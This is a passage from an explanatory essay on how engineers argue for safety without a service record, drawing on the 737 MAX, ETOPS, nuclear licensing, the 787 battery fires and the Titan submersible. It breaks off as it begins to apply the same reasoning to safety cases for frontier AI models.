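Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, the report found that Boeing was the catalyst but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. These included inadequate training and poor maintenance (Euronews, 2019), as well as pilot errors (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

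The House Committee concentrated on Boeing and the FAA. It recorded doubts about maintenance at both airlines, noting that photographs supposedly of the sensor repair turned out to show a different aircraft. But it defended the pilots, noting that both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. JATR had no maintenance experts and reached no conclusion about maintenance. The NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations, which dealt only with the gap between how Boeing and the FAA expected crews to react and how they actually reacted.

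Investigators disagree most sharply about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the false readings to electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB replied that a bird had probably struck the sensor, and that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew.

These disputes matter for assigning blame but do little to support the safety argument. A badly repaired sensor, a wiring fault and a bird strike are all single failures, and an airliner should survive any of them. The safety argument also assumed that ordinary airline crews would respond correctly and quickly. If the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews made mistakes, those mistakes are further evidence against that assumption.

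### Boeing's reply and the reforms

Boeing said it had followed accepted practice. It told the FAA in December 2018 that it had found no process violation in its failure analysis, its treatment of repeated activation or its removal of MCAS from the manual. In an internal review in early 2019, the FAA also concluded that MCAS complied with the regulations.

This reply is at least partly right. Boeing took its assumptions about pilots from FAA guidance, and JATR found that it had followed the changed product rule. But JATR also found that Boeing had departed from its own instructions for safe design, which told engineers to try to remove a hazard, or add protective features or warnings, before relying on pilots. JATR found numerous shortcomings in how Boeing applied the industry's development guidelines, too. The House Committee concluded more broadly that if an aircraft could comply with the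 regulations and still have two such crashes, the regulations themselves must be defective.

The changes to the aircraft addressed its weak points. The FAA's review of the MAX (2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated activation as the second. According to Boeing, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the control column. In January 2020 Boeing also recommended simulator training, which it had spent years trying to avoid. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

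Changing the certification process took longer. In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure and that the FAA develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The Act also restricts delegation of critical design features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. In August 2024 the FAA completed new rules on system safety assessments, based on work that an advisory group had finished in the early 2000s. JATR had urged the FAA in 2019 to speed up the rules so that manufacturers could no longer rely on what the panel called "geriatric guidance".

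## What do engineers use when there is no service record?

The FAA could have written special conditions for MCAS if it had recognised the function as novel. Special conditions are safety requirements for a particular aircraft design. Regulators and certification companies have similar procedures for offshore equipment, nuclear reactors and long flights over water. In each case, engineers have to argue from something other than a service record, and the argument usually depends on them noticing what is new.

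### Rules for one aircraft

The FAA's general rules reflect the aircraft it has already certified, so they may not cover a "novel or unusual design feature". When they don't, the FAA writes special conditions, which should make the feature as safe as the general rules make the rest of the aircraft. According to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2003), the conditions apply at first to a single model, and later to any other model on the same certificate that has the same feature. Anyone can comment on a draft, and the FAA allowed 45 days for comments when it revised its special conditions for the Boeing 777 in 2003.

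Without a service record, engineers try to use their understanding of how a feature can fail to write the rule that experience would eventually have produced. This requires someone to recognise that the feature is novel and then foresee how it will fail. The FAA recognised the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries as novel and wrote special conditions for them, but two of the batteries overheated badly in service.

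### Technology qualification

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment, publishes DNV-RP-A203, a general procedure for new technology. Its stated aim is to ensure that the failures engineers consider, and the work they do on each, are relevant and complete (DNV, 2019). Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, accepts the procedure and counts "known products used in a new way" as new technology.

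DNV GL's *Additive manufacturing* (2017), a guideline on 3D-printed parts for ships, describes six steps. Engineers define what the technology must do and the conditions it will meet. They divide it into elements and rate how new each one is. For the new elements, they list the possible failures and estimate how likely and how serious each is. They plan tests and analyses for those failures and set the pass marks in advance. They then carry out the plan and compare the results with the original requirements. If the work reveals a new way the technology could fail, they may have to change the design or the requirements and repeat some of the steps.

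The rating uses a grid, in which 1 means no new technical uncertainties and 4 means demanding new challenges.

| Experience of the application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only elements in category 1 can go through the ordinary design process. The dairy's relief valve would be in category 1 at another dairy just like the original ones. At the condensed-milk plant, it would be in category 3 if this were a new use for such valves, even though nobody had altered it. If it also had new software, it would be in category 4.

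NASA's criteria, which *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan* (2026) applies to a planned space telescope, classify technologies as new, engineering or heritage. A technology is new if its application is novel, or if the project needs more from it than anyone has demonstrated in performance, form or integration with other parts. The engineering class covers development work that uses well-understood parts and methods within their demonstrated capability. According to the plan, the classification always involves some judgement.

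Combinations of familiar parts are easy to misjudge. DNV GL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2012) warns that a system of proven components may count as new if they are assembled in a new way. The 2017 guideline recommends at least a simplified assessment of every subsystem, even familiar ones, because new elements may affect them in unforeseen ways. Such an assessment would have covered the 737's unchanged angle-of-attack sensors.

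The people who fill in the grid can still misclassify a system. A version of MCAS had flown on a military tanker, and its low-speed use on the 737 was new, so a cautious engineer might have rated it 4. Boeing's engineers saw nothing "new or novel" in it, so they would presumably have rated it 1 and done no further work under this procedure.

The procedure worked well in Norway's Longship project, which captures carbon dioxide from industrial plants for storage. Fortum Oslo Varme, which runs a waste-to-energy plant, chose a Shell process that absorbs carbon dioxide with chemicals called amines. The process already had a reference plant at Boundary Dam in Canada. According to CCS Norway's *Developing Longship*, the Canadian plant had different flue gas and looser emission limits, and amines can break down into substances that may cause cancer. Fortum therefore built a pilot plant to test the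 process at its own site. Heidelberg Materials also required a pilot test at its cement plant in Brevik, although its process had already qualified for an earlier Norwegian project. One test campaign at Brevik ran for about 7,400 hours.

The formula for failure-free use implies that 7,400 hours without a failure could show only that failures happen less often than about once in 2,500 hours. This limit mattered little at Brevik because the main questions were how much carbon dioxide the plant would capture and how much amine would escape, and a pilot plant can measure both every hour it runs. A pilot plant would be much weaker evidence that a pressure vessel will not burst.

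In technology qualification, engineers treat a system as fit for use once they have listed and dealt with every way it might plausibly fail. If they leave a failure off the list, they won't test for it, however thorough their other tests are.

### Reactors with no operating history

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.43(e) covers reactor designs that achieve safety in new ways. An applicant can either demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these, or test a prototype plant. The regulations define a prototype as a plant that resembles the standard plant in all features and size, but may have extra safety features to protect the public and staff during the tests.

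The analysis consists largely of computer models of the reactor's physics. Engineers check the models against experiments, then use them to calculate how accidents would unfold when full-scale tests would be too dangerous. Engineers have to assume that the models are still accurate for a plant larger than the experiments and under more extreme conditions, and that the analysis covers the accidents that matter.

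A full-size prototype removes the doubt about scale but provides little evidence about rare accidents. If one reactor runs for a year without an accident, this shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that such reactors average fewer than three accidents each per year. The prototype is mainly useful for checking whether temperatures, pressures and flows match the predictions. If they do, the calculations for rarer events become more credible.

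Since 29 April 2026, applicants have also had the option of using a new set of rules called Part 53, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Part 53 keeps the substance of the older rule. It lists prototype testing, analysis, test programmes and operating experience, and lets applicants combine them. The eCFR text also requires applicants to consider how safety features affect one another, and to use computer models only within the range of conditions for which they have qualified those models.

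Two other provisions of Part 53 deal more directly with missing experience. Nuclear engineers normally carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of parts into the probability of an accident. The rule allows other systematic evaluations, which Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* calls important for technologies without the data or operating history for a full assessment. The rule also requires extra layers of protection to compensate for uncertainty, including gaps in knowledge and the limits of models. For most accidents, the safety analysis may not rely exclusively on one design feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust".

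In October 2026 the NRC began letting companies cite, as further evidence, an earlier authorisation of their design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), both of which can approve demonstration reactors. The company must still show how that authorisation satisfies the NRC's own rules and address any change in the design, its function, hazards or site, or the assumptions behind the earlier approval.

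This resembles the change analysis in a proven-in-use claim and shares its weakness. When the NRC (2026) proposed the rule in April, it expected not to repeat technical reviews that the other departments had already done. If those departments missed a hazard unrelated to the changes, the NRC will have fewer chances to find it. The NRC is also under pressure to work quickly. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the NRC to finish approvals of new designs within 18 months, and that critics accused his administration of reducing the regulator's independence.

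### Twin-engine flights over the ocean

If one engine fails on a twin-engine airliner, the other has to carry it to an airport. The FAA has therefore long barred these aircraft from flying more than an hour from a suitable airport without special permission. The arrangements for longer flights are called ETOPS, or extended operations.

The older way to get permission was to build up a service record. An aircraft and engine combination normally needed 250,000 engine-hours in the world fleet before the FAA would consider it for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport. It then needed at least a year of reliable flying on those routes before it could go up to 180 minutes away.

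The record had to show a low rate of engine shutdowns in flight. The current limit for flying up to 180 minutes from an airport is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 50,000. Suppose each engine on a twin-engine aircraft shuts down at that rate during a ten-hour flight. The chance that one of them shuts down is about one in 2,500. If the aircraft is then three hours from an airport, the chance that the other shuts down on the way is about one in 17,000. Multiplying these chances gives one double failure in about 42 million flights.

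This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. It would greatly underestimate the risk if a mechanic had assembled the same oil pipe wrongly on both engines, or if the extra load made the surviving engine more likely to fail.

Even the 250,000 hours leave some doubt about the shutdown rate. A fleet with a shutdown rate exactly at the 180-minute limit would average five shutdowns in that time. An engineer who saw five could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 0.042 per 1,000 hours, twice the limit. The FAA compares the observed rate with the limit and does not allow for this uncertainty.

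#### The Boeing 777

Boeing wanted the 777 to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport from the day it entered service, when it would have no service record. In May 1994 the FAA issued special conditions allowing this. They had five elements: design for reliability, lessons from earlier aircraft, tests, demonstrated reliability, and a system for tracking problems. The FAA considered the five together an acceptable substitute for experience in airline service, but it did not consider any one of them sufficient alone.

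In the first of two main tests, each type of engine had to complete 3,000 simulated flight cycles on a test stand. In the second, Boeing had to fly an aircraft with each engine type for 1,000 cycles. The FAA chose many short flights because engines shut down most often during take-off and climb. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), the shutdown rate during take-off is six to sixteen times the average for the whole flight.

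Neither test could measure the shutdown rate. Even if every cycle on the stand had lasted two hours, an engine with a shutdown rate exactly at the 180-minute limit would have had only about an 11 per cent chance of shutting down during the test. But the tests could reveal damage that had not yet caused a failure, so their value depended heavily on what engineers did with the engine afterwards.

The original special conditions did not require anyone to take the tested engines apart. All three engine makers did so anyway, with Boeing's cooperation, and found parts in an abnormal condition, which they classed as minor deviations. Nobody had to investigate how these might develop, and some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns and diversions in airline service. The FAA later reviewed the test data and concluded that more thorough inspection and analysis could have revealed most of the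 engines' early failure modes.

The FAA took this as support for the 3,000-cycle test, provided a proper inspection follows. The conclusion is reasonable, but the reviewers already knew which parts later failed. An engineer looking at slight wear in 1995 would have had to pick it out from many harmless marks. In its 2003 revision, the FAA required engineers to take the whole engine apart after the test and analyse every abnormal condition as a possible cause of a shutdown.

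By the FAA's count, only 91 of the 1,000 cycles in the flight test lasted two hours or more, although the point of ETOPS approval is to allow long flights. During hours in the cold at high altitude, trapped water may freeze or parts may bind, and a test stand at sea level is unlikely to reproduce either. The FAA therefore replaced the 1,000 cycles with fewer, longer flights to airports in varied climates, including diversions on one engine.

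In January 2008, a British Airways 777 lost thrust on both engines as it approached Heathrow after a long, cold flight from Beijing, and landed short of the runway. Everyone survived. British investigators concluded that ice from water in the fuel had probably restricted the flow to both engines. Neither testing nor more than twelve years of 777 service had exposed the hazard in time.

#### The present rules

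The FAA made early approval a permanent option in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (Federal Register, 2007). Appendix K, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, of the FAA's airworthiness rules now lets manufacturers of twin-engine aircraft choose among three methods.

| Method | Service needed first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Service experience | 250,000 engine-hours, which the FAA may reduce | Shutdown rate within the limit, review of every shutdown, test of a diversion on one engine |
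| Early ETOPS | None | Lessons from earlier aircraft, design analysis, engine test and inspection, long demonstration flights, problem tracking |
| Combined | 15,000 engine-hours | Early ETOPS evidence without the long demonstration flights, plus the one-engine diversion test |

For early approval, the engine must complete at least 3,000 simulated flights and three simulated diversions at the highest thrust it can sustain continuously. Engineers then take it apart completely. If the aircraft depends on its auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, that unit must also complete 3,000 cycles. Technologies new to the manufacturer and substantially new manufacturing techniques need their own tests.

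The 15,000 hours in the combined method are too few to establish a shutdown rate. An engine with a shutdown rate exactly at the 180-minute limit would have a 74 per cent chance of completing them without a shutdown, and one that shut down five times as often would still have a 22 per cent chance. The hours are more useful for finding early faults that appear under airline conditions.

The corrective-action system deals with faults that appear during development. The manufacturer must promptly report certain problems to the FAA and propose a solution to each before putting it into effect. The number and type of failures in the flight tests must also match what the FAA would expect of aircraft it has already approved for ETOPS. This last requirement relies on an argument from similarity, which is weaker the more the new aircraft differs from those already approved.

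A manufacturer that used early approval must keep tracking and reporting problems after approval, and must propose changes to the design, the manufacturing process or the way airlines operate and maintain the aircraft, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. A separate provision, quoted by ARSA (2024), an association of aircraft repair firms, limits the engine shutdown rate for the world fleet. The limit for 180-minute approval is the same 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours as before. The FAA therefore still requires a service record under early approval, but sees it later.

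Problems in service can lead the FAA to withdraw part of an approval. In April 2018 it limited Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines to routes within 140 minutes of an airport, down from up to 330. Some compressor blades vibrated at high thrust under certain combinations of temperature and altitude, and the vibration could crack them. If one engine shut down, the pilots would normally run the other at high thrust for the rest of the flight, which made it more likely to fail too. The two failures were therefore no longer independent, and the risk of losing both engines grew with the length of the diversion.

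Airlines had been finding cracked blades during inspections, and the FAA acted before a 787 lost both engines this way, so the monitoring worked. But a low shutdown rate on ordinary flights is weak evidence that the remaining engine will keep running during a diversion, when it works much harder than usual.

### Known and unknown hazards

The 3,000-cycle engine test is one kind of accelerated life test, in which engineers compress years of wear into weeks. Another kind uses heat. For many electronic parts, a higher temperature speeds up ageing by the factor

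A = e^((E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how sensitive the ageing process is to heat. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a part that normally runs at 55°C ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C. A thousand hours in the oven then represent nearly nine years of use. If E is really 0.4 electronvolts, the factor is only 12, and the same test represents about sixteen months.

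Engineers need to know what kind of ageing a life test measures before they can interpret the result. Heat will not make a programming mistake show up any sooner. A life test may reveal an unexpected problem, as the 777's engine tests did, but the number of years it represents applies only to the kind of ageing the engineers designed it to measure.

In a formal proof, engineers write down mathematically what a program must do, then prove that it does so for every permitted input, including inputs nobody would have thought to test. For the dairy's controller, they might try to prove that the valve opens within one second of the pressure passing 6 bar. The attempt would fail and expose the averaging mistake. If they had written instead that the controller must act on the average of the last ten seconds, the proof would succeed and the vessel could still burst. A proof about the code reused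 on Ariane 5 would have been just as useless if engineers had assumed that the values would stay within Ariane 4's range.

Safety margins can protect against causes that nobody has identified. Suppose the dairy's vessel can withstand 12 bar, and the averaging mistake delays the valve until the pressure reaches 9 bar. The vessel survives even though nobody knew about the mistake. The engineers only needed to know that too much pressure is dangerous and how much the steel can take. The margin helps less if corrosion has thinned the steel, and not at all against a danger unrelated to pressure.

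Engineers can check a margin by testing at the limits of the expected conditions. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) cites NASA's practice of running some qualification tests at environmental extremes. NASA runs these tests once for each design, however many copies it builds, unless the design changes.

A diverse backup also protects against unknown causes because it works differently from the main system, unlike a second copy. The dairy could add a bursting disc, a thin metal plate that breaks at 8 bar and needs no sensor or software. At the condensed-milk plant, the valve fails on one demand in twenty. If the disc fails on one demand in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 20,000. But both could fail together if dried milk blocked a pipe that led to them.

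Appendix K requires a twin-engine aircraft to have at least three independent sources of electrical power for ETOPS. For ETOPS beyond 180 minutes, certain electrically powered fuel pumps and valves must have another independent source. A designer can provide a spare generator without predicting why one will fail, but somebody has to know that losing electrical power is dangerous.

Of these methods, only staged introduction is likely to reveal a hazard nobody had imagined, because it exposes the system to real use. The operator starts with a few units, mild conditions or close supervision, and expands only if the results are good. The older route to ETOPS approval did this by moving from 60 minutes to 120 and then to 180. A prototype reactor with extra safety features is another example, and AI developers do something similar when they release a new model to a small group of users first.

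Engineers can use the number of failure-free uses so far to help decide how fast to expand. After N such uses, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/N. If the next stage has k times as many uses, the expected number of failures could be as high as 3k, which is 30 for a tenfold expansion and six for a doubling. Slower growth lowers this limit but cannot reduce it to zero, so staged introduction suits systems whose early failures people can survive and correct. If a system's first failure could be catastrophic, its early stages need safety margins and backups that do not depend on the service record.

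Somebody also has to be willing to stop when a stage goes badly. Boeing kept delivering the 737 MAX after its first crash.

Each stage must also last long enough. A device whose counter overflows after 50 days would pass a 30-day trial no matter how many copies were tested.

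## How did the substitutes fail in the Boeing 787 battery and the Titan submersible?

Boeing chose lithium-ion batteries for the 787 when no other large airliner had permanently installed, rechargeable ones. OceanGate, an American company that took passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, built its submersible Titan with a carbon-fibre hull when other deep-diving craft used steel or titanium. Neither design had a service record, so both companies relied on tests, calculations and the history of something similar.

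On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The aircraft had flown for only 169 hours. Nine days later, another battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. Nobody died in either incident. Regulators grounded the 787.

### A nail through one cell

Each battery had eight cells in a metal case. A damaged cell can go into thermal runaway, in which its temperature and pressure rise uncontrollably, and the heat can set off the cells beside it. The FAA knew about this danger, and the second of the nine special conditions it issued for the batteries in 2007 required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure.

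According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing classified a battery venting smoke with fire as catastrophic and one venting without fire as hazardous. It identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire and added protections against overcharging. It classified a short circuit inside a cell as hazardous because it assumed the damaged cell would release smoke but leave neighbouring cells intact.

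The main evidence for this assumption was a single test. In November 2006 the battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell vented smoke, and the neighboring cells warmed but did not vent. But GS Yuasa used a pre-production battery without the ground wire that would connect its case to the aircraft, and ran the test at the temperature of a typical flight, not at the battery's maximum of 70°C. After the incidents, American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

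| Battery case | Test at 30°C or cooler | Test at 70°C |
|---|---|---|
| Not grounded | Runaway stayed in one cell (GS Yuasa; Japanese investigators) | Runaway spread (American investigators) |
| Grounded, as on the aircraft | Runaway spread (Japanese investigators) | Runaway spread (Japanese investigators) |

One or two tests per combination are too few to show how often runaway would spread, but GS Yuasa had tried the only one of the four combinations in which it did not spread. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) explains why the ground wire probably mattered at Takamatsu. The first cell swelled, melted its insulation and touched a metal bar, which let a large current flow through the grounded case. This caused electrical arcs that helped the runaway spread.

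Boeing never wrote down its assumption that runaway would stay in one cell, and neither the Boeing employees who reviewed the safety assessment on the FAA's behalf nor the FAA's own engineers noticed the omission. They should have questioned the assumption when applying the second special condition. But the NTSB, in a May 2014 letter to the FAA, recalled testimony that Boeing and the FAA had applied that condition only to failures that caused both smoke and fire. Boeing had already assumed that an internal short circuit could not cause a fire, so nobody required a test to check.

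Boeing had also received two warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery burned at the company that made the charger, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system, probably because repeated deep discharge and fast charging had caused an internal short circuit. After each event, the manufacturers changed the electronics to prevent the suspected abuse, but they did not design the battery to survive a short circuit from another cause. At a hearing in 2013, a Boeing witness cited the 2009 event as a case where runaway had not spread. The NTSB replied that the test had not been designed to determine whether runaway would spread.

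### Two failures in 52,000 hours

Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. It based this on GS Yuasa's experience with about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells of similar mechanical design, none of which had failed.

That may have been enough experience if the industrial cells were a fair comparison. A 787 carries two of these batteries, with sixteen cells in total. Under the formula for failure-free use, it takes 480 million cell-hours without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that an aircraft has fewer than one venting in 10 million hours. If all 14,000 industrial cells ran continuously, they would reach that total in about four years.

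The NTSB accepted the statistical method but found no documented comparison of how the aircraft and industrial cells would be used. Only the aircraft cells, for example, go through changes in altitude. GS Yuasa acknowledged some difference in chemistry but argued that it could affect only the consequences of a failure, not its probability. A proven-in-use claim would have required analyzing all these differences.

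By the second incident, the 50 aircraft in service had flown just under 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of ventings in that time was 52,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.0052. The chance of two or more was therefore:

1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135

If Boeing's figure were right, the chance of two or more failures in the hours flown would be about one in 74,000. Boeing could have been that unlucky, but a mistake in the prediction is a far better explanation. Suppose an engineer had been 99.9 per cent sure of Boeing's figure and had given a 0.1 per cent chance to a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours. Two or more failures are about 7,000 times as likely at the higher rate, so the engineer's confidence in Boeing's figure should fall to about 12 per cent.

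Boeing based its failure rate on the assumption that aircraft cells would fail as rarely as industrial ones. Without that assumption, the record of the 14,000 industrial cells can't show how often the aircraft battery would fail, however long they ran. Putting a higher rate into the same calculation would therefore not have fixed the argument.

The calculation also treats the two failures as independent, but they may not have been. Both happened in January, and the Japan Transport Safety Board noted that cold favours deposits of lithium metal, which it thought might have contributed to the short circuits. A shared cause would make two failures close together more likely than one in 74,000, but it would also be a factor that Boeing's model had left out.

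### A steel box

The 787 returned to service in April 2013 with a modified battery. Boeing added insulation between the cells and reduced the electrical stress on them, to make a first failure less likely and to stop it from spreading. It also put the battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure with a duct to carry hot gas out of the aircraft.

The enclosure changed the safety argument because its protection does not depend on how often cells fail or why. Boeing had to show that the enclosure could contain the worst effects of a burning battery. Engineers can test that by making a battery fail inside it, so they no longer had to wait 10 million hours to check the key claim.

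In January 2014 a cell in one of the modified batteries overheated and vented on a parked 787 at Narita, near Tokyo. This time, according to the NTSB's preliminary information, the enclosure contained the liquid that escaped. But it was the third venting in less than 250,000 flight hours, so cells were still failing far more often than Boeing had originally predicted.

However, the box cannot keep a failed battery working. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that a switch inside the Takamatsu battery had very likely disconnected it when the cell vented, which the battery's designers had not expected. The Board asked the FAA to reconsider the risk of losing all electrical power.

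Investigators never determined what caused the short circuits. The damage in Boston had destroyed the evidence, and the NTSB could not tell which of two cells failed first. It found manufacturing practices that could have introduced wrinkles or metal debris into cells. France's accident investigators objected that nobody had found debris in the Boston battery or proved that the wrinkles caused harm. They wanted the official findings to state that the root cause was unknown.

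### The Titan's hull

On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres on its way to the Titanic, which lies at about 3,800 metres. All five people on board died, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull, which spreads the pressure evenly. The Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with walls 12.7 centimetres thick and a titanium dome at each end. This design made it lighter and cheaper to transport and launch, and gave it more room for passengers.

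It was OceanGate's second such hull. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, the first made 31 dives in the Bahamas, including one to 3,939 metres with people on board. OceanGate found a crack in that hull in May 2019 and retired it after further inspection and a pressure test revealed more damage.

In 2020 OceanGate tested two one-third scale models of the replacement hull. They failed at pressures equivalent to depths of 3,000 and 3,300 metres, both shallower than the Titanic wreck. OceanGate and a structural contractor blamed waviness in the layers of fibre, which weakens the material. The manufacturer therefore made the full-size cylinder in five layers and had each one cured separately. To save money, OceanGate did not first test a scale model made this way. Waviness appeared again, and OceanGate ground down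 the raised areas, which cut some of the fibres and left the waviness below the surface.

OceanGate and the contractor also calculated that the hull would have a safety factor of 1.83 at 6,000 metres. This implies that it would not fail until nearly 11,000 metres, more than three times the depth at which either model had failed. The calculation used theoretical values for the material's strength. The contractor recommended measuring the real values, but OceanGate's documents indicate that nobody did.

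Titan's finished hull passed four tests in a pressure tank, the deepest equivalent to 4,200 metres. OceanGate had once hoped for a hull that would last 10,000 dives, and had been willing to accept 1,000. According to the Canadian investigators, engineers using a novel material would normally put full-scale hulls through hundreds or possibly thousands of uncrewed dives or pressure tests. If every test carried the same risk, four successes would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of failure in each test was below about 53 per cent.

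### Successful dives as proof

The Titan reached the Titanic in 2021 and 2022, and each safe return could look like more evidence that the hull was strong enough. According to The Maritime Executive, the US Coast Guard found that Rush had misrepresented the submersible as indestructible.

The Titan imploded on dive 88. Even if all 87 earlier dives had gone to the Titanic in the same hull, they would have shown only that the risk was below about 3.4 per cent per dive. Many were far shallower, including eleven off the coast of Washington state in 2021 that went no deeper than 170 metres.

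Even that figure assumes the hull stayed the same from one dive to the next. Carbon fibre can accumulate damage, so a deep dive may weaken the hull even as it shows that the hull was strong enough that day. A hull that will last 20 deep dives and one that will last 1,000 both come back safely from the first 19. To tell them apart, engineers have to examine the hull for damage or test identical hulls until they break.

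### Monitoring in place of testing

When the contractor asked OceanGate how it had modelled fatigue, the gradual weakening caused by repeated dives, OceanGate replied that its acoustic monitoring would detect damage in real time and that it had already demonstrated this on the first hull.

Eight sensors inside the Titan's hull picked up the noises carbon fibres make when they break, and a computer counted the loud ones. If the count reached a red threshold, the pilot was supposed to abandon the dive. The idea had some basis, since US Navy researchers had written about acoustic monitoring of composite hulls in 1988.

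The system could protect people only if the noises began early enough for the Titan to escape. OceanGate's procedures allowed more than three hours for it to surface from its last known depth, though the pressure would have started to fall as soon as it began to rise. OceanGate never showed that the system would reliably give enough warning. The first hull could not have shown this, because it had not imploded when OceanGate retired it. In a 2015 model test, a carbon-fibre end dome failed without any warning from the strain gauges, which measure how much a material deforms. OceanGate thought the dome had buckled. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concludes that the Titan's hull also buckled.

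To set a useful alarm, engineers need to know what a hull sounds like before it fails and how long the noises last. They can learn this by testing similar hulls to failure, but OceanGate was using the monitoring to avoid those tests. The system also reset its count after each dive and did not run while a ship was towing the Titan. The crew could not check during a dive whether the acoustic sensors were working. Seven of the 16 strain gauges had stopped working properly before the last dive.

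On 15 July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as the Titan surfaced from dive 80. OceanGate did not inspect the hull thoroughly, and four days later the Titan dived to 3,840 metres again.

The strain gauges had recorded a change. In an undamaged hull, strain rises in proportion to depth. The Canadian investigators found that on a dive in August 2021, strain measured by a gauge at the top of the cylinder rose 21 per cent faster over the first 300 metres than over the whole dive. On the dive four days after the bang, it rose 98 per cent faster. The two dives looked nearly identical over the full depth, so an engineer who checked only the overall curve would have missed the difference.

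According to the NTSB, OceanGate should have taken the Titan out of service after dive 80. The monitoring had therefore produced useful evidence eleven months before the implosion, but OceanGate analysed the data too poorly to recognise it. OceanGate would have found it harder to keep diving if it had decided beforehand which strain readings would make it retire the hull.

The investigators could not reconstruct everything that happened next. The NTSB thinks that layers of the hull separated at the end of dive 80 and that something else damaged it further after dive 82, but could not establish what. OceanGate had left the Titan outdoors in Canada over the winter, where water could have frozen inside the carbon fibre. The Canadian investigators could not determine whether the bang caused the change in strain. The US Coast Guard did not settle where the failure began, but gCaptain reports that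 it named two probable places, the adhesive joint at the forward dome and the forward end of the carbon-fibre hull.

The monitoring data from the last dive did not survive. About five seconds before the implosion, the support ship received a message that the crew had dropped two weights. The submersible was about 500 metres above the seabed, and OceanGate's procedures called for dropping them closer to the bottom. The crew may have been responding to an alarm or just slowing their descent.

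### Who could object

Several people had challenged OceanGate's safety argument. In January 2018 its director of operations reported visible gaps and separated layers in pieces cut from the ends of the first hull, and asked for a full inspection before anyone dived in it. OceanGate dismissed him after a meeting the next day. The viewport's manufacturer rated it for only about 650 metres and recommended a certified alternative, which OceanGate declined to buy.

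That March, the chair of an industry committee urged OceanGate to let a classification society oversee its tests. These societies are independent bodies that check a vessel's design and construction against published rules. They do not generally approve carbon-fibre hulls, but some have rules for alternative materials, so OceanGate could have sought approval without giving up the design. When the Bahamas told OceanGate that it had to get the Titan classified to register it there, OceanGate stopped pursuing registration. Canada's transport department knew that the Titan operated from St. John's but did not know that it was unregistered, and did not inspect it.

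The FAA could have refused to approve the 787 battery, and several groups of engineers reviewed Boeing's work, but they missed an assumption that Boeing had not written down. This shows that official review can fail badly when the reviewers accept the applicant's account of what can go wrong. The FAA still had the power to ground the aircraft once that account proved false, and it did so nine days after the Boston fire. Nobody outside OceanGate could ground Titan after the bang.

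In 2014 the NTSB asked the FAA to set up panels of independent experts to advise on new technology early in certification. A battery specialist on such a panel might have asked why GS Yuasa had left out the ground wire. The Titan's critics did ask questions of that kind, but they had no power to require answers from OceanGate before the submersible dived.

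## What do safety cases for frontier models rest on in place of a service record?

A new frontier model has almost no record of its own when its developer decides whether to release it, so part of the case for its safety comes from how earlier models behaved. The continuity argument is that a new model is probably safe because earlier, similarly trained models showed no dangerous behaviour in use. Boeing similarly predicted how often the 787's battery would fail from a record of industrial cells that had never flown.

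Developers combine it with three other arguments: that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, and that tests have found no disposition to cause it. Since October 2025, Anthropic has explained its reasoning in unusual detail in a series of reports on its Claude models. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports.

### The model cannot do it

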